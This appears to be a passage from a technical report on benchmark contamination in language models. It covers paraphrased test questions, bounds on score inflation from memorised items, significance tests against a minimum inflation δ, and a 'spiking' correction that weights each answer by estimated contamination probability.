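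Training on close variants of test questions can inflate scores too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies questions that have the same meaning as test questions but different wording. According to the paper's summary, training on them raised scores by up to 22 points, including on questions from the same benchmark that had no such duplicate in the training data. The gains did not usually extend to related benchmarks. A tester who writes new questions in the benchmark's style could miss this inflation, because the model's score on those questions would also be inflated.

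#### Evidence that links a flag to a score

Marking memorised questions as wrong gives an upper limit on how much they could have inflated a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this for four base models, counting a question as memorised if the model wrote it out unprompted. Average scores over 20 benchmarks fell by 1.3 to 16.6 points. The detected leaks could have added at most this much, because the models might have solved some of those questions anyway.

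The true inflation could be much smaller than the drop in score. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 91.2% on GSM8K, but only 17.2% when the 80.1% of questions it had written out were counted as wrong. That implies an accuracy of about 92% on the questions it wrote out and 86% on the rest. If the rest were unseen and equally hard, contamination would have added about 5 points, not the full 74-point drop. But a model that has memorised 80% of a test set has probably also trained on the remainder, so the 86% may be inflated too. Only a test on new questions could show how large the inflation is.

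The most direct evidence is a gap between scores on the benchmark and on equally hard new questions, measured under the conditions that the developer used for the published score. These conditions matter because, as the results for Qwen2.5-Math showed, a large gap when the model answers without working can disappear once it is allowed to reason. The tester should also check whether the gap is large enough to matter. Dekoninck and colleagues let the tester choose a minimum, δ, and the null hypothesis becomes "the inflation is at most δ". In the earlier example with 500 pairs and a 5-point gap, the p-value is 0.013 when δ is zero, but about 0.08 when δ is 2 points.

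The tester can also check which questions produce the gap. If memorisation caused a 5-point gap, the gap should be mostly on the questions that a separate test flags as memorised. Suppose that test flags 100 of the 500 questions. A gap of 20 points on those and about 1 point on the others would be good evidence that memorisation raised the score. A gap of 5 points on both groups would suggest that the rewritten questions are harder. Flagged questions may differ in other ways, such as length, so the tester should confirm that a clean model doesn't show the same pattern.

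Developers can get better evidence by "spiking" the training data, as Wei, Li and colleagues propose. They insert some test questions at random and record which ones, which lets them convert a likelihood score into a probability c that the model trained on a given question. They also use another model's results to estimate the probability r that their model would have answered correctly without contamination. Each question then contributes

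c × r + (1 − c) × (1 if the model answered correctly, otherwise 0).

For example, a correct answer with c = 0.9 and r = 0.4 contributes 0.46 instead of 1. Ten spiked questions were enough to calibrate c, but estimating r took several hundred clean ones.

The correction worked well when moderate or heavy contamination affected random questions. When only easy questions had leaked, it increased the error from half a point to 11 points, because the estimates of r were too low for those questions. A developer who applies the correction therefore needs to know roughly how hard the leaked questions were, and should report both the raw and corrected scores.
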